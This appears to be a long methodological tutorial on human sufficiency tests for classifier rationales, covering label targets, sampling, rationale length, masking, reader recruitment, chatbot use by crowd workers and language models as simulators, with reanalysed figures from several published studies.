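For the palate of a beer, readers chose the reference sentiment 85% of the time from one rationale and 31% from the other. Readers can therefore give different answers depending on which extract they see from the same review, which is one reason a high score may be weak evidence about the model. For hotel location and service, the counterfactual rationales succeeded only slightly more often than guessing, but they left out most of the information readers would have needed to name the reference label.

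The cleanliness reviews are a special case. Chang and colleagues write that their counterfactual rationales led people to the opposite sentiment 69% of the time, but their detailed results give 62% (69% is the figure for beer palate). When answers must also give the right aspect, success falls to 8%, about half the rate of guessing. They explain this by saying that reviewers usually write little about cleanliness and have a clear opinion of it. A review that praises the clean rooms rarely also complains about dirt, so the selector takes a complaint about something else, such as the location. A reader who answers "location, negative" has chosen the opposite sentiment, but about the wrong aspect.

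Asking readers to name the aspect is useful for ordinary rationales too. From rationales for the reference label on cleanliness, readers identified the sentiment correctly 96% of the time, but they identified both the sentiment and the aspect only 52% of the time. A test that asked only for the sentiment would not have shown that almost half of the extracts left unclear what the reviewer was judging. Tests of rationales from texts on several topics should therefore ask for the topic as well as the label.

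### The questions side by side

| Question | What people see | What counts as success | What a high score supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human sufficiency: what is the label? | The rationale only | A match with the target label | People can recover the label from the rationale, if the score is well above the random-text baseline |
| Forward simulation: what did the model answer? | The full input and the explanation | A match with the model label | The explanation helps people predict the model, if they do worse without it |
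| Counterfactual simulation: what will the model answer now? | The original input, the model's answer, the explanation and a changed input | A match with the model's new answer | The explanation helps people predict the model on related inputs, if they do worse without it |
| Support rating: does this support the label? | The full input, the label and the explanation | The answer "yes" | People accept the explanation as a reason for a label they already know |
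| Counterfactual rationale: what is the label? | Only the text selected for the opposite label | The label opposite to the reference label | The input contains text that can lead people to the opposite label, and the method can find it |

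## Preparing the items: target label, examples, length and masking

Before recruiting readers, researchers have to choose a target label, a set of texts, how much of each text to show and what to replace the rest with. Each choice can change the score by several points, and some can change which explanation method scores highest.

### Which label counts as correct

Suppose a classifier is right on 90 of 100 film reviews, and researchers test two kinds of rationale on all 100.

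| | Rationales A | Rationales B |
|---|---|---|
| Readers give the reference label on the 90 correct predictions | 88 | 86 |
| Readers give the reference label on the 10 errors | 8 | 1 |
| Accuracy against the reference label | 96% | 87% |
| Accuracy against the model label | 90% | 95% |

With only two labels, a reader who doesn't give the reference label when the classifier is wrong has given the model label. Readers of A therefore match the model label on 90 reviews (88 + 2), and readers of B on 95 (86 + 9). A scores nine points higher than B when the target is the reference label, but five points lower when it is the model label.

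Rationales A are useful for saving reading time, and rationales B for explaining the classifier, including its mistakes.

The two targets differ only on the ten reviews the model got wrong. On the other 90, A and B differ by only two answers. If a sample of 100 texts has $E$ errors and readers give the reference label on $e$ of them, accuracy against the reference label minus accuracy against the model label is $2e - E$ points. For A that is 16 − 10 = 6, and for B it is 2 − 10 = −8. With three or more labels, a reader can miss both targets, so the formula no longer holds and every answer has to be scored against each target. This requires no further answers from readers, so it is worth doing with two labels as well.

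### Drawing the texts

Many researchers leave out texts that the classifier got wrong. Shen and colleagues used only correctly classified reviews. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) also used only correctly classified texts in the main experiment of *Evaluating Saliency Explanations in NLP by Crowdsourcing*, a study in which 800 crowd workers guessed the labels of film reviews and news items from their most important words. Lu, Li and colleagues explain that methods for scoring word importance usually do badly on misclassified texts. This is a good reason to include such texts, because leaving them out hides the weakness.

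*Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification* shows how much it can hide. Half of the 100 texts in each dataset were errors that the classifier had made with high confidence. Readers saw three fragments and guessed the class. A guess that matched the model label earned 1 point if the reader was confident and 0.5 if not, a wrong guess lost the same amount, and "no preference" scored 0. These are average scores for Amazon product reviews:

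| Source of the fragments | Correct predictions | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| LIME (varies the text and fits a simple model to the changes in the prediction) | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Grad-CAM-Text (ranks phrases by their gradients) | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| DeepLIFT, phrases (traces the prediction back through the network, relative to a blank input) | 0.47 | −0.01 |
| Random phrases | 0.13 | 0.12 |

DeepLIFT did far better than random phrases on the classifier's correct predictions but slightly worse on its errors. Its phrases may simply reflect what the review says, which would lead readers to the model's label only when the classifier is right.

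A random sample will usually contain too few model errors to show this. With ten errors, a single answer changes the score on errors by ten percentage points. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal used equal numbers of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives, so that someone who always gave the true label would match the model only half the time. They were running simulation tests, but the same sampling works for human and automated sufficiency tests.

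Over-sampling errors makes the overall average unrepresentative of the classifier in ordinary use. DeepLIFT's phrases averaged 0.23 over the half-and-half sample, but for a classifier that is right 90% of the time, the expected score would be 0.9 × 0.47 + 0.1 × (−0.01), or about 0.42. It is best to report the scores for the two groups separately, then combine them in an average weighted by the classifier's real error rate.

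Texts that a model misclassifies also tend to be harder for people. In a second experiment, Lu and colleagues used only misclassified texts, and readers who saw 40 random words recognised the topic of 24% of news items, compared with 73% in the first experiment. The random-word baseline for misclassified texts therefore has to be measured on those same texts.

Lu and colleagues also scored this second experiment against the reference label, which makes it hard to interpret. Readers who saw the five words ranked highest by integrated gradients (a method that adds up gradients between a blank input and the full text) got 74 of the correctly classified film reviews right, but only 21 of the misclassified ones. Lu and colleagues take the low scores as a sign that the explanations reveal the misclassification. They may be right, but readers could also answer "I don't know", and those who saw five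 random words did about as badly, getting 19 right. Counting how often readers gave the model's label would have shown whether the explanations revealed the misclassification.

The labels should also be balanced. An uneven split rewards people who guess the more common label, and people may also recognise one label more easily than the other. In the study by Shen and colleagues, readers who saw a random half of a film review identified 84% of the positive reviews and 63% of the negative ones. With rationales of the same length, the figures were 84% and 78%. The next table applies these rates to samples with different shares of positive reviews.

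| Positive reviews in the sample | Rationale | Random text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 79% | 67% | 12 points |
| 50% | 81% | 73.5% | 7.5 points |
| 80% | 83% | 80% | 3 points |

The advantage over random text is four times as large in the first row as in the last, even though the readers and rationales are the same in every row. Samples that include model errors need to be balanced on both the reference label and the model label. Hase and Bansal do this with four equal groups.

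A test whose items all come from one class can't show whether people can tell the classes apart. In the study by Namazov and colleagues, a legal expert assessed ten court cases, all of which involved human rights violations. Even if the expert had accepted every rationale, we wouldn't know whether they would also have seen a violation in rationales from cases without one.

### How much text to show

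Lei and colleagues' cost function penalises every selected word, on the assumption that people find short selections easier to interpret. Shen and colleagues tested that assumption with LimitedInk, a classifier that extracts rationales of a length chosen in advance. It has the same two-network design as Lei and colleagues' classifier and keeps the penalty for switching between selected and unselected text, but replaces the penalty per word with one for missing the target length:

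$$\Omega(m) = \lambda_1 \sum_i |m_i - m_{i-1}| + \lambda_2 \lVert \mathrm{sort}(m) - \hat{m} \rVert$$

Here $m$ is the mask, and $\hat{m}$ is a list of zeros followed by one 1 for each word the rationale should contain. For a text of five words and a target of two, $\hat{m}$ is (0, 0, 0, 1, 1). Sorting a mask that selects the first and last words gives this same list, so the second penalty is zero. Sorting a mask that selects three words gives (0, 0, 1, 1, 1), which differs from $\hat{m}$ in one place. Sorting discards the positions of the selected words, so this term controls only how many words the network selects.

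Shen and colleagues trained five versions, which keep 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% or 50% of the text. They applied each version to 100 film reviews from the Movies dataset, all correctly classified. The dataset's reviews average 774 tokens, so even the 10% rationales had about 77 tokens on average.

Longer extracts help readers whatever they contain, so Shen and colleagues made a separate random-text baseline for each length. They drew random spans with the same total number of words as the rationale and matched the number of spans to LimitedInk's average for the dataset. They replaced hidden words with ellipses of random length to keep readers from working out how long the review was.

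This makes ten versions of every review, and a worker who saw several of them would piece the review together. To prevent this, Shen and colleagues split the 100 reviews into 20 batches of five and made ten tasks from each batch, five with LimitedInk's rationales and five with random text. Each task contained all five reviews, each at a different length, and the lengths rotated across the five tasks of each type. The first task showed review 1 at 10%, review 2 at 20% and so on, and the second showed review 1 at 20% and review 2 at 30%. They divided 200 qualified workers into ten groups and let each group do only one of the ten tasks in a batch, so nobody saw a review twice.

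The plan was for seven workers to complete each task, for a total of 1,400 assignments. In six days, 110 workers completed 1,169 of them. Each assignment had five reviews, which gives 5,845 answers, or about 585 for each combination of method and length.

One weakness of the rotation is that, in the paper's printed plan, groups one to five receive LimitedInk's rationales and groups six to ten receive random text. If that held for every batch, no worker saw both kinds, and a difference between the two sets of workers could be mistaken for a difference between the two kinds of text. Switching which groups receive which kind after half of the batches would prevent this.

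The table shows the share of reviews that readers identified correctly. The last column averages the two labels and subtracts random text from LimitedInk.

| Length | LimitedInk: negative | LimitedInk: positive | Random: negative | Random: positive | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56% | 58% | 57% | 70% | −6.5 points |
| 20% | 61% | 77% | 60% | 74% | +2 points |
| 30% | 76% | 78% | 61% | 78% | +7.5 points |
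| 40% | 76% | 85% | 63% | 79% | +9.5 points |
| 50% | 78% | 84% | 63% | 84% | +7.5 points |

LimitedInk's average rises by 12 points when rationale length increases from 10% to 20%, by another 8 at 30%, 3.5 at 40% and only 0.5 at 50%. Most of its advantage over random text comes from negative reviews. At 30% and 50%, readers recognised positive reviews equally well from LimitedInk's rationales and from random text.

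### Checking the LimitedInk statistics

At the 10% length, Shen and colleagues report an overall accuracy of 0.61 with LimitedInk and 0.63 with random text. They conclude that the shortest rationales are largely not the best for human understanding, citing a significant difference between the two conditions (p = 0.02).

The significance test compares the groups' average answers, with "positive" coded as 1 and "negative" as 2, when it should compare their accuracy. A difference in averages only shows that one group answered "negative" more often. On a balanced sample, someone who always answers "positive" and someone who always answers "negative" are both right half the time, but their averages are 1 and 2, which is as far apart as possible.

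The printed standard deviations don't fit this code either. If every answer is 1 or 2, the standard deviation can't exceed 0.5, which is the value for an even split. The paper gives 0.71 for LimitedInk and 0.54 for random text.

The likely cause is that workers could also choose a third answer, "It's an Empty Input". The other published figures show roughly how often they did. With LimitedInk at 10%, workers identified 56% of the negative reviews, and 66% of their "negative" answers were right, so they must have given 0.56 / 0.66, or about 0.85, "negative" answers per negative review. The same calculation gives 0.83 "positive" answers per positive review, which leaves about 16% of answers for the third option. For random text it leaves about 4%, if the two labels were equally common. Coding the "Empty Input" answers as 0 produces standard deviations of about 0.72 and 0.57, close to the printed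 ones.

So the significant difference may come largely from how often readers thought the text was empty. LimitedInk's low score at 10% may have the same explanation. Among readers who chose a label, about 68% were right with LimitedInk and 66% with random text. It is unclear why anyone would call 77 tokens empty. Some rationales may have failed to display, or readers may have mistaken fragmented rationales for an error.

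The 0.61 is doubtful too. Accuracy over all answers has to lie between the accuracies for the two labels, which are 0.56 and 0.58.

Even with the printed accuracies, the two-point difference at 10% is smaller than its standard error of almost three points. The shortest rationales therefore have no clear advantage over random text, but the data don't show that they are worse. The advantage at 30% and above is much clearer, at about three to four standard errors, although repeated answers from the same workers about the same reviews make these standard errors somewhat too small.

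A score for one length is hard to interpret without comparing it to a score for random text of the same length, and a method that beats random text at one length may not do so at another. The flattening near 40% is weaker evidence for a general rule because it comes from one method and one set of long reviews. Each length also had its own trained version of LimitedInk, so a 20% rationale isn't simply the 10% rationale with more words added.

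### Very short rationales can work

Lu and colleagues got good results with much less text. From five words of a film review, readers identified 74 of 100 labels with words selected by integrated gradients and 25 with random words. The second figure is below the 50 expected from guessing because "I don't know" counted as a wrong answer. This exaggerates the difference between the two conditions, but 74 is still well above 50. The reviews had at most 256 tokens and were shorter than those in Movies, so a few strong words may have represented the whole review better.

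More words did not always help. With integrated gradients, the number of correct labels was 74 with 5 words, 81 with 10, 87 with 20, 80 with 30 and 87 with 40. Lu and colleagues use the term "Flip" for cases where readers recognise a label from fewer words but miss it with more. In one negative review, readers were right with 5 and 10 words, which included "problem", and wrong with 20 or more. Flips occurred in 28 of the 100 reviews. Some must be due to chance, since different workers judged each length and each result depends on only five answers.

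A limit on length can be a number of words or a percentage of the text. Percentages are convenient, but similar percentages can leave very different amounts of text. Jain and colleagues kept 30% of each film review (more than 200 tokens) and 20% of each sentence in SST, a collection of short opinions about films (about three tokens). Reporting the number of tokens next to the percentage makes studies easier to compare. Testing two or three lengths is better still, because a single length may favour one method.

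### Words, phrases and broken fragments

A rationale of a given length can be one passage, several phrases or scattered words. In the FRESH study, random text alone gained 19 points on film reviews from being contiguous. Layout and length are easy to confuse, though, as Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's comparison of words and phrases shows. Readers saw either three single words or three phrases of two to four words. These are average scores for scientific abstracts, which readers had to assign to computer science, mathematics or physics:

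| Method | Three words | Three phrases |
|---|---|---|
| LRP (passes the prediction back through the network's layers) | 0.26 | 0.44 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Random | 0.07 | 0.29 |

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni recommend showing important words from LRP and DeepLIFT together with their context. This is sensible advice for readers, but the phrases contain two to four times as many words, and random text gained more from the switch from single words to phrases than either method did. LRP's lead over random text fell from 0.19 to 0.15, and DeepLIFT's fell from 0.19 to 0.09. Comparing three phrases with six to twelve single words would have been a fairer test of layout.

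Contiguous fragments can also be useless if they start and stop in the wrong places. Namazov and colleagues tested two extraction methods, ISR and MaRC, and required ISR's fragments to be at least five tokens long. ISR's output for a dispute over a flat in Moscow includes "the city . 6 . on an" and ". f . and the". In the final evaluation, a legal expert saw only the rationales and found that, in nine of ten cases, ISR's fragments neither supported a violation nor were sufficient to establish one. MaRC failed on both counts in seven cases.

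MaRC's rationales were far less sufficient than another expert's, even though they were longer in total (5,183 tokens against 3,959). The human rationales were whole paragraphs or long uninterrupted passages, averaging 44 tokens, while MaRC's averaged 31. The expert said the methods sometimes cut off a critical term just before or after the fragment.

Extending each fragment to the nearest sentence boundary would fix this, but it also adds words that the method did not select, and those words may be what reveals the label. The random spans therefore need the same extension, and the score then measures the method and the extension together.

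### Word order and gaps

Interfaces usually show the selected words in their original order, but some list them separately. Order matters when a rationale contains a negation, because "good, not bad" and "bad, not good" use the same three words to mean opposite things. Researchers can measure how much of the score depends on order by showing the words in order to some readers and shuffled to others. If shuffling doesn't change the score, people are probably relying on individual words such as "superb", and the test would not show whether the rationale preserved the relations between words.

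The marks that replace hidden words also give readers information. Lu and colleagues printed one dot per hidden word, so readers could see the length of the text and the position of each visible word. They argue that this suits a classifier that also receives word positions, and that it prevents distant words from looking like neighbours. The LimitedInk study used ellipses of random length, which hide the text's length and the visible words' positions but preserve their order.

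Dots are better if readers should have the same information as the classifier. Random ellipses are better if length or position could reveal the label, for instance because angry reviews tend to be short or the verdict comes last. Closing the gaps without a mark is risky because "not" and "good" from different sentences would then read as one phrase. The random-text baseline needs the same marks as the rationales, so that any clue from length is present in both conditions.

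### Highlighting instead of hiding

Highlighting the important words in the full text, as in forward simulation, relies on people reading the colours as intended.

In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) tested how people interpret shading that marks word importance. Fifty crowd workers each saw 150 sentences from reviews, with every word in a shade of red that supposedly showed its importance to a model. They rated how important one word in each sentence had been to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7. The shades were random, so no other feature of a word helped predict the right answer.

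The shade had by far the largest effect on the ratings, but other features also had an influence:

- Ratings rose with the length of the word up to about eight letters, probably because longer words have a larger coloured area.
- Words with a strongly positive or negative meaning received higher ratings than neutral words.
- The same shade received lower ratings in longer sentences.
- Ratings increased over the course of the experiment.

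Some people also rated importance by their own judgement instead of the system's colouring. One participant, unsure why a full stop would be important, rated it 3 even though the system had coloured it red. A second study, with 25 German speakers and a fact-checking task, confirmed the effects of word length, sentence length and time. Showing bar charts instead of colours removed the effect of word length. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) found that a word's rating also depends on the colour of the words next to it, and that left and right neighbours have different effects.

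Hiding the rest of the text avoids the problem of shades, because a word is either visible or not. People can still give more weight to emotional words, or change how they answer as they go along. Showing each reader the items in a different random order keeps the second effect from favouring one method.

### Keeping the question visible

In tasks like MultiRC, readers would need to see the question as well as the candidate answer. Suppose the rationale is "the ship left Southampton in April" and the candidate answer is "April". The answer is true if the question is when the ship left, but if the question is when it sank, the rationale doesn't show whether the answer is true. Readers who couldn't see the question would have to guess which case applied.

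Showing readers the question creates a different risk. They may look for the candidate answer in the rationale and say "True" if they find it. An extraction method that picks passages containing the candidate answer's words would then push readers towards "True" even when the answer is false. Reporting accuracy on the false answers separately will reveal this. The question also has to be visible in every comparison condition.

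### What each comparison condition isolates

A score of 85% could be excellent or poor, depending on how well readers score with other text. The following invented accuracies are for readers' predictions on a balanced set of film reviews, scored against the reference label.

| What readers see | Accuracy | Difference from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| No text | 50% | |
| Random text | 70% | 20 points from seeing any text of this length |
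| Rationale | 85% | 15 points from the method's selection |
| Human rationale | 92% | 7 points that a better selection could add |
| Full text | 97% | 5 points lost even with good extracts |

The no-text condition measures how well people can answer from the labels, the question and the marks for hidden words alone. Readers have to choose a label in this condition, because if they could say "I don't know", most presumably would, and the score would fall below chance. The automatic counterpart is the fully masked input that Namazov and colleagues use as the baseline for machine sufficiency.

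Comparing a rationale with random excerpts from the same text shows how much the selection of words helps readers predict the label, provided that the excerpts match the rationale in length, number of fragments and masking. A single random excerpt may happen to include the reviewer's verdict, so it helps to draw several for each text and give them to different readers.

Human rationales show what a good selection of text can achieve, but they are not an upper limit. Carton and colleagues point out that people sometimes mark the wrong text. People may also mark more or less text than the method being tested selects, and then length accounts for part of the difference in results.

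Having people label the full texts shows how hard the task is for them and how often they disagree with the dataset's labels. The classifier's score on full texts can't replace this check. On MultiRC, Jain and colleagues' classifier had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.68 with the full passage, while readers given human rationales reached an accuracy of 0.87.

When the target is the model label, neither of the last two conditions gives an upper limit on accuracy. As in forward simulation, people who understand every review perfectly still miss the model label wherever the classifier was wrong. In the first example, they would match the model on only 90 reviews, while readers of rationales B matched it on 95. Human rationales that support the reference label have the same limitation.

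## Choosing who predicts: crowd workers, students, experts or language models

In one rationale from the beer reviews, the reviewer praises a frothy head "with excellent retention". A beer drinker knows that this means the foam lasts, and that lasting foam is good. Someone who never drinks beer can rely only on the word "excellent", and without it might not know which label to predict. Human accuracy therefore depends on the readers as well as the rationale, and a score is hard to interpret without a description of them.

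Readers differ in task knowledge and language skill. Language skill matters more for rationales than for full texts, because a fragment gives little context to work out an unfamiliar word. Readers' beliefs about the subject can also affect their answers. If the visible words include the title of a film they have seen, they may answer with their own opinion of it. If they think most reviews are favourable, they will probably answer "positive" when unsure. Motivation matters too, since someone paid per item earns less by spending time on a difficult fragment.

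The best people to predict the labels are the kind who will use the explanations. Crowd workers are a reasonable choice for film reviews, but a rationale from a court decision may be meant for lawyers, the parties to the case or both. Researchers can then recruit several groups and report a score for each. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), a study in law, collected answers from lay people, law students, lawyers and several language models.

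### Recruiting readers and keeping them attentive

A qualification test should check that people can do the task when they have the whole text. For film reviews, ten complete reviews with obvious verdicts are enough. Rationales are a poor choice for this test, because using one method's rationales selects people who happen to find that method clear. The pass mark must also be high enough to exclude people who guess. With two labels, a guesser has a 19% chance of getting at least four of five answers right, but only about a 1% chance of getting at least nine of ten.

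The same reasoning applies to attention checks during the test. A complete short review with an unmistakable label makes a good check, because an attentive reader will label it correctly. Dropping readers who get many ordinary rationales wrong is a mistake, because it raises any method's score. It also removes more people from the random-text condition, where even careful readers make many errors.

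Instructions need to state what readers should predict, for example "guess what the computer answered" or "guess what the reviewer thought of the film". They should also explain the gaps in the text and state whether readers may skip an item. A few practice items with feedback let people get used to fragments before their answers count. The feedback should stop once the real items begin, because otherwise readers gradually learn how a method picks words and become better than newcomers at predicting labels from its rationales.

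Readers' answers can change over a session as they tire or find a routine, even if each reader gets the items in a different random order. Comparing accuracy in the first and last third of each session will show whether this happened.

Paying readers per item encourages them to rush, especially through long rationales. A 230-token extract takes much longer to read than ten keywords, so readers should earn more for it. A bonus for correct answers encourages care, but it also gives readers a reason to search the web for a phrase from the rationale and find the full review.

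The number of readers per item involves a trade-off with the number of items. Suppose readers recognise the label 90% of the time for half of the items and 50% of the time for the rest, and the budget covers 300 answers. The standard error, the typical sampling error of the score, then depends on how researchers spread the answers:

| Items | Readers per item | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | 2.6 points |
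| 100 | 3 | 3.1 points |
| 50 | 6 | 3.7 points |

More items give a more precise average, but having several readers per item helps researchers find which rationales people disagree about (see the section on scoring). Researchers also need enough different readers in total. If two readers answer all 300 questions, the score may be precise for those two but may not generalize to other people.

### Thirty students and ten keywords

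Students are a common alternative to paid crowds. In *An Additive Instance-Wise Approach to Multi-Class Model Interpretation*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) asked 30 university students to infer the sentiment of 50 film reviews from ten keywords per review. The keywords came from LIME, L2X (introduced in *Learning to Explain*) or the researchers' own method, AIM. The classifier had labelled all 50 reviews correctly, so the model label and the reference label were the same.

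Students could also answer "neutral / can't decide". Vo and colleagues excluded these answers from their accuracy figures and reported their share separately. The last two columns of the table show accuracy recalculated from those published averages. One counts every neutral answer as wrong, and the other gives it half a point, which a forced guess would earn on average.

| Method | Accuracy without neutral answers | Neutral answers | Accuracy, neutral = wrong | Accuracy, neutral = half |
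|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM | 90.1% | 8.4% | 82.5% | 86.7% |
| LIME | 84.1% | 19.2% | 68.0% | 77.6% |
| L2X | 83.0% | 12.2% | 72.9% | 79.0% |

AIM does best in every column. LIME is slightly ahead of L2X only because its score leaves out the reviews its readers gave up on, which were almost a fifth of the total. L2X is ahead under both ways of counting them. Letting readers skip items is fine as long as the skipped items still count in the score.

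The keywords explain much of the difference in neutral answers. About 37% of LIME's keywords were punctuation marks or common words such as "the", compared with 8% of AIM's. LIME also picks each word only once, while AIM can repeat a word such as "worst" several times. On average, AIM's ten words formed only about 2.5 groups of duplicates or related words.

Thirty students are probably more alike in education and reading habits than paid crowd workers are, and they may answer a researcher's questions more carefully than workers paid by the item. Both differences would tend to raise accuracy and make it less representative of the public. Vo and colleagues had no crowd to compare the students with, so the size of this effect is unknown. They also didn't test readers on ten random words, so their study can rank the three methods but can't show how much any of them improves on random text.

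The advantage of using students today is that researchers can watch them answer in person. Researchers can no longer assume that online participants answer the questions themselves.

### Crowd workers who ask a chatbot

Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West asked workers on Mechanical Turk to summarise research abstracts in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023). They used keystroke records and a classifier that recognises machine-written text to estimate that 33–46% of the workers had used a large language model. A follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), estimated the share at about 30% on a summarisation task. Asking workers not to use language models, and disabling copy and paste to make it harder, cut the share by about half.

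More recent evidence suggests that language model use differs greatly between platforms. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, surveyed 250 participants and found language model use in under 10% of responses on Prolific, a recruitment platform for research, and over 80% on Mechanical Turk. Their countermeasures reduced language model use but did not always improve the data. A worker who is told not to use a chatbot may write a careless answer instead.

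*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) also reports that AI-assisted submissions are uncommon, but adds that they routinely pass approval. If they come from a few accounts, researchers could remove most of them by finding and excluding those accounts.

*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, nine of whom admitted using generative AI to fill in parts of the survey. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowds, 44 had observed workers using language models. The figure was 60% among those with more than five years of experience, so less experienced researchers may have missed some cases. The most common signs were a machine-like writing style and unusually fast answers, and 28 of the 44 mentioned each. Among the 31 who had taken precautions, 21 had warned workers,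 19 had used attention checks and 10 had disabled copy and paste.

All of this evidence concerns written answers, while participants in a human sufficiency test mostly click on a label. A click has no writing style and leaves no useful keystrokes, so the best-known methods of detecting chatbot use don't apply. But participants may also be less tempted to use a chatbot. Reading five words takes less time than copying them into a chatbot, although this is hardly true of a 200-token passage.

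Workers can also hand the whole task to an agent, a program that operates the browser and clicks the answers. Xu and Malkin found no agents among their participants, but *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (2026) warns that such contamination becomes harder to prevent as inexpensive, openly available agents spread. An attention check based on a video still separated people from agents well in early 2026. In a study by Çelebi, Exley and colleagues, cited in *Generative Gap Filling*, 98% of Prolific respondents passed the check, compared with 17% of 240 agent runs. Agents are improving quickly, so researchers should try such a check on current agents before relying on it.

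Chatbot answers change the meaning of a human sufficiency score. If a share $s$ of the answers comes from chatbots with accuracy $c$, and people's own accuracy is $h$, then

$$\text{measured accuracy} = (1-s)\,h + s\,c$$

In a hypothetical test, people predict 75% of labels correctly from the rationales and 65% from random text, while a chatbot gets 90% and 86%. If 30% of the answers come from the chatbot, the measured scores are 79.5% and 71.3%. Both overstate people's accuracy, and the advantage of the rationales shrinks from 10 points to 8.2. The advantage would have grown if the chatbot had gained more from the rationales than people do, so nobody can tell from the scores alone whether the measured advantage is too large or too small.

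A chatbot can predict labels well even when it is given random text instead of a rationale. The film reviews in these datasets have been online for years, so the chatbot may have been trained on them and may recognise a review from a fragment that wouldn't help a person predict the label.

Majority votes don't remove the problem either. If each worker has a 30% chance of using a chatbot, at least two of the three answers will come from chatbots for 22% of items. Workers who use the same chatbot will also tend to make the same mistakes. The 2023 follow-up study found that language models make workers' texts more alike. If the same is true of labels, readers will appear to agree more than they really do.

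Some countermeasures suit a labelling task. The interface can show rationales as images instead of text, and record how long each answer took and whether the reader left the page. For a few items, readers can also explain their choice of label in one sentence, which makes keystroke records useful again. Xu and Malkin recommend analysing those records and including questions designed to expose AI. Respondents to the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues stressed fair pay and short, meaningful tasks, and one preferred a small in-house group whose answers could be spot-checked. Because none of these measures is certain to work, Velutharambath and colleagues suggest calculating the results with and without the suspicious answers to show whether a conclusion depends on them.

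### Explanation as communication

Some researchers use a program as the reader on purpose. Treviso and Martins (2020), in *The Explanation Game*, describe explanation as communication between an explainer and a "layperson", either of which can be a human or a machine. A classifier $C$ labels a text $x$. The explainer $E$ receives the text and the label, and picks out a few words as a message. The layperson $L$ receives only the message and has to name the classifier's label. The communication success rate is the share of texts for which this works:

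$$\text{CSR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\, C(x_n) = L(E(x_n, C(x_n))) \,\big]$$

When the layperson is human, this is simply human accuracy with the model label as the target.

The machine layperson is a deliberately weak linear classifier that learns a weight for each word and adds up the weights of the words in the message, regardless of order. Treviso and Martins argue that a simple model encourages simple messages, whereas a more powerful one could predict well even from bad explanations.

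People and the program were both tested on 200 film reviews and 200 sentence pairs. For the film reviews, people saw the selected words in random order as a word cloud. For the sentence pairs, they saw the second sentence in full and a word cloud of the words selected from the first, and had to say how the two sentences relate. The table shows the communication success rates for four explainers of the same classifier.

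| How the explainer picks words | Reviews: people | Reviews: program | Sentence pairs: people | Sentence pairs: program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest gradients | 73.5% | 84.5% | 65.8% | 72.5% |
| Erasure (removes the most important word, then looks for the next) | 89.3% | 94.0% | 72.5% | 73.5% |
| Attention (the weights the classifier itself puts on words) | 89.3% | 93.0% | 72.0% | 76.5% |
| Joint training with the program | 96.8% | 98.5% | 58.0% | 93.5% |

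On film reviews, broadly the same explainers score best with people and with the program. On sentence pairs, the jointly trained explainer scores by far the highest with the program but the lowest with people.

The likely cause is that the explainer and the program had developed a private code. They were trained together to maximise the success rate, so any word could come to stand for a label, whatever it means to people. Treviso and Martins tried to prevent this by banning common words such as "the" from messages and by usually hiding the classifier's label from the explainer during training. A separate experiment on film reviews shows why hiding the label was needed. The success rate rose from 93.0% when the explainer never had access to the label to 99.9% when it always did, but with constant access the explainer used a much less varied set of words.

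A code for film reviews can use words like "good" and "bad", which people already understand. Hardly any words indicate the relation between two sentences as consistently. People named the reference label for 70% of the sentence pairs when shown the jointly trained explainer's words, and for 83% when shown words that other people had marked as evidence.

People and programs can also perform differently without any joint training. Given the words that Lei and colleagues' method selected from film reviews, an average of 39 per review, the program matched the classifier's label on 93.5% of reviews and people on only 79%. That many shuffled words are hard for a person to make sense of, while a program can easily add up their weights.

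The human results come from only four annotators, two for the film reviews and two for the sentence pairs, and the acknowledgements list colleagues as participants in the experiments. None of the annotators saw random words for comparison. The human result of 58% for the jointly trained explainer is still strong evidence against trusting a program's score alone, because the same program had given that explainer 93.5%.

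### Large language models as simulators

A large language model needs no training on the explanations, so it is unlikely to learn a code that only it and one explainer share. But it already has extensive knowledge of the classification task. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) investigated how much this knowledge distorts the results when language models replace people in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*.

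Their procedure differs from a human sufficiency test, in which readers see the explanation but not the full text. The simulator first receives a description of the task and, depending on the condition, 20 example texts with the classifier's labels and some explanations. It then has to predict the classifier's label for 20 new texts, which it receives in full but without explanations.

The researchers compared three kinds of explanation on six datasets, using four simulators with at most 15 billion parameters each. LIME scored the importance of words in the examples, a small language model wrote free-text explanations, and several methods described the classifier's internal computations as "concepts", each represented by a few words. Half of the texts were ones the classifier had mislabelled, so a simulator that always gave the reference label would score 0.5.

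Each condition had a matching baseline without explanations. One baseline, which contained only the task description and the class names, still scored above 0.7 on several datasets. To score 0.7, a simulator that is right about all of the classifier's correct predictions must also match 40% of its errors, since 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7. Evidently, another model would make many of the same errors.

Explanations added little to the simulators' scores. Three of the four simulators averaged around 0.64 to 0.68 in all conditions, and concepts generally improved their scores by only one to three points. Free-text explanations did not reliably help any of the three, and LIME's scores helped only Qwen-3.5-9B. The fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, did worse with every kind of explanation.

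Poché and colleagues suggest that simulators mostly solve the classification task themselves instead of predicting the classifier's label. The clearest evidence comes from IMDB, a dataset of film reviews. Simulators there almost always matched the reference label but matched the classifier's label only 45–53% of the time, because they failed to predict its mistakes.

A comparison of two explanation methods supports the same view. For a set of short biographies, one method described the concept for "dentist" with words such as "Dentistry" and "teeth". The other gave "Scholarship", "Professor" and "Faculty" as evidence against the label. The first description is much more informative, yet both methods had an average score of 0.712. Explanations helped more on a difficult dataset, where the simulator had to distinguish emotions such as anger and annoyance. Explicitly telling the simulator to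 imitate a classifier even when it disagreed with the classifier generally lowered its scores.

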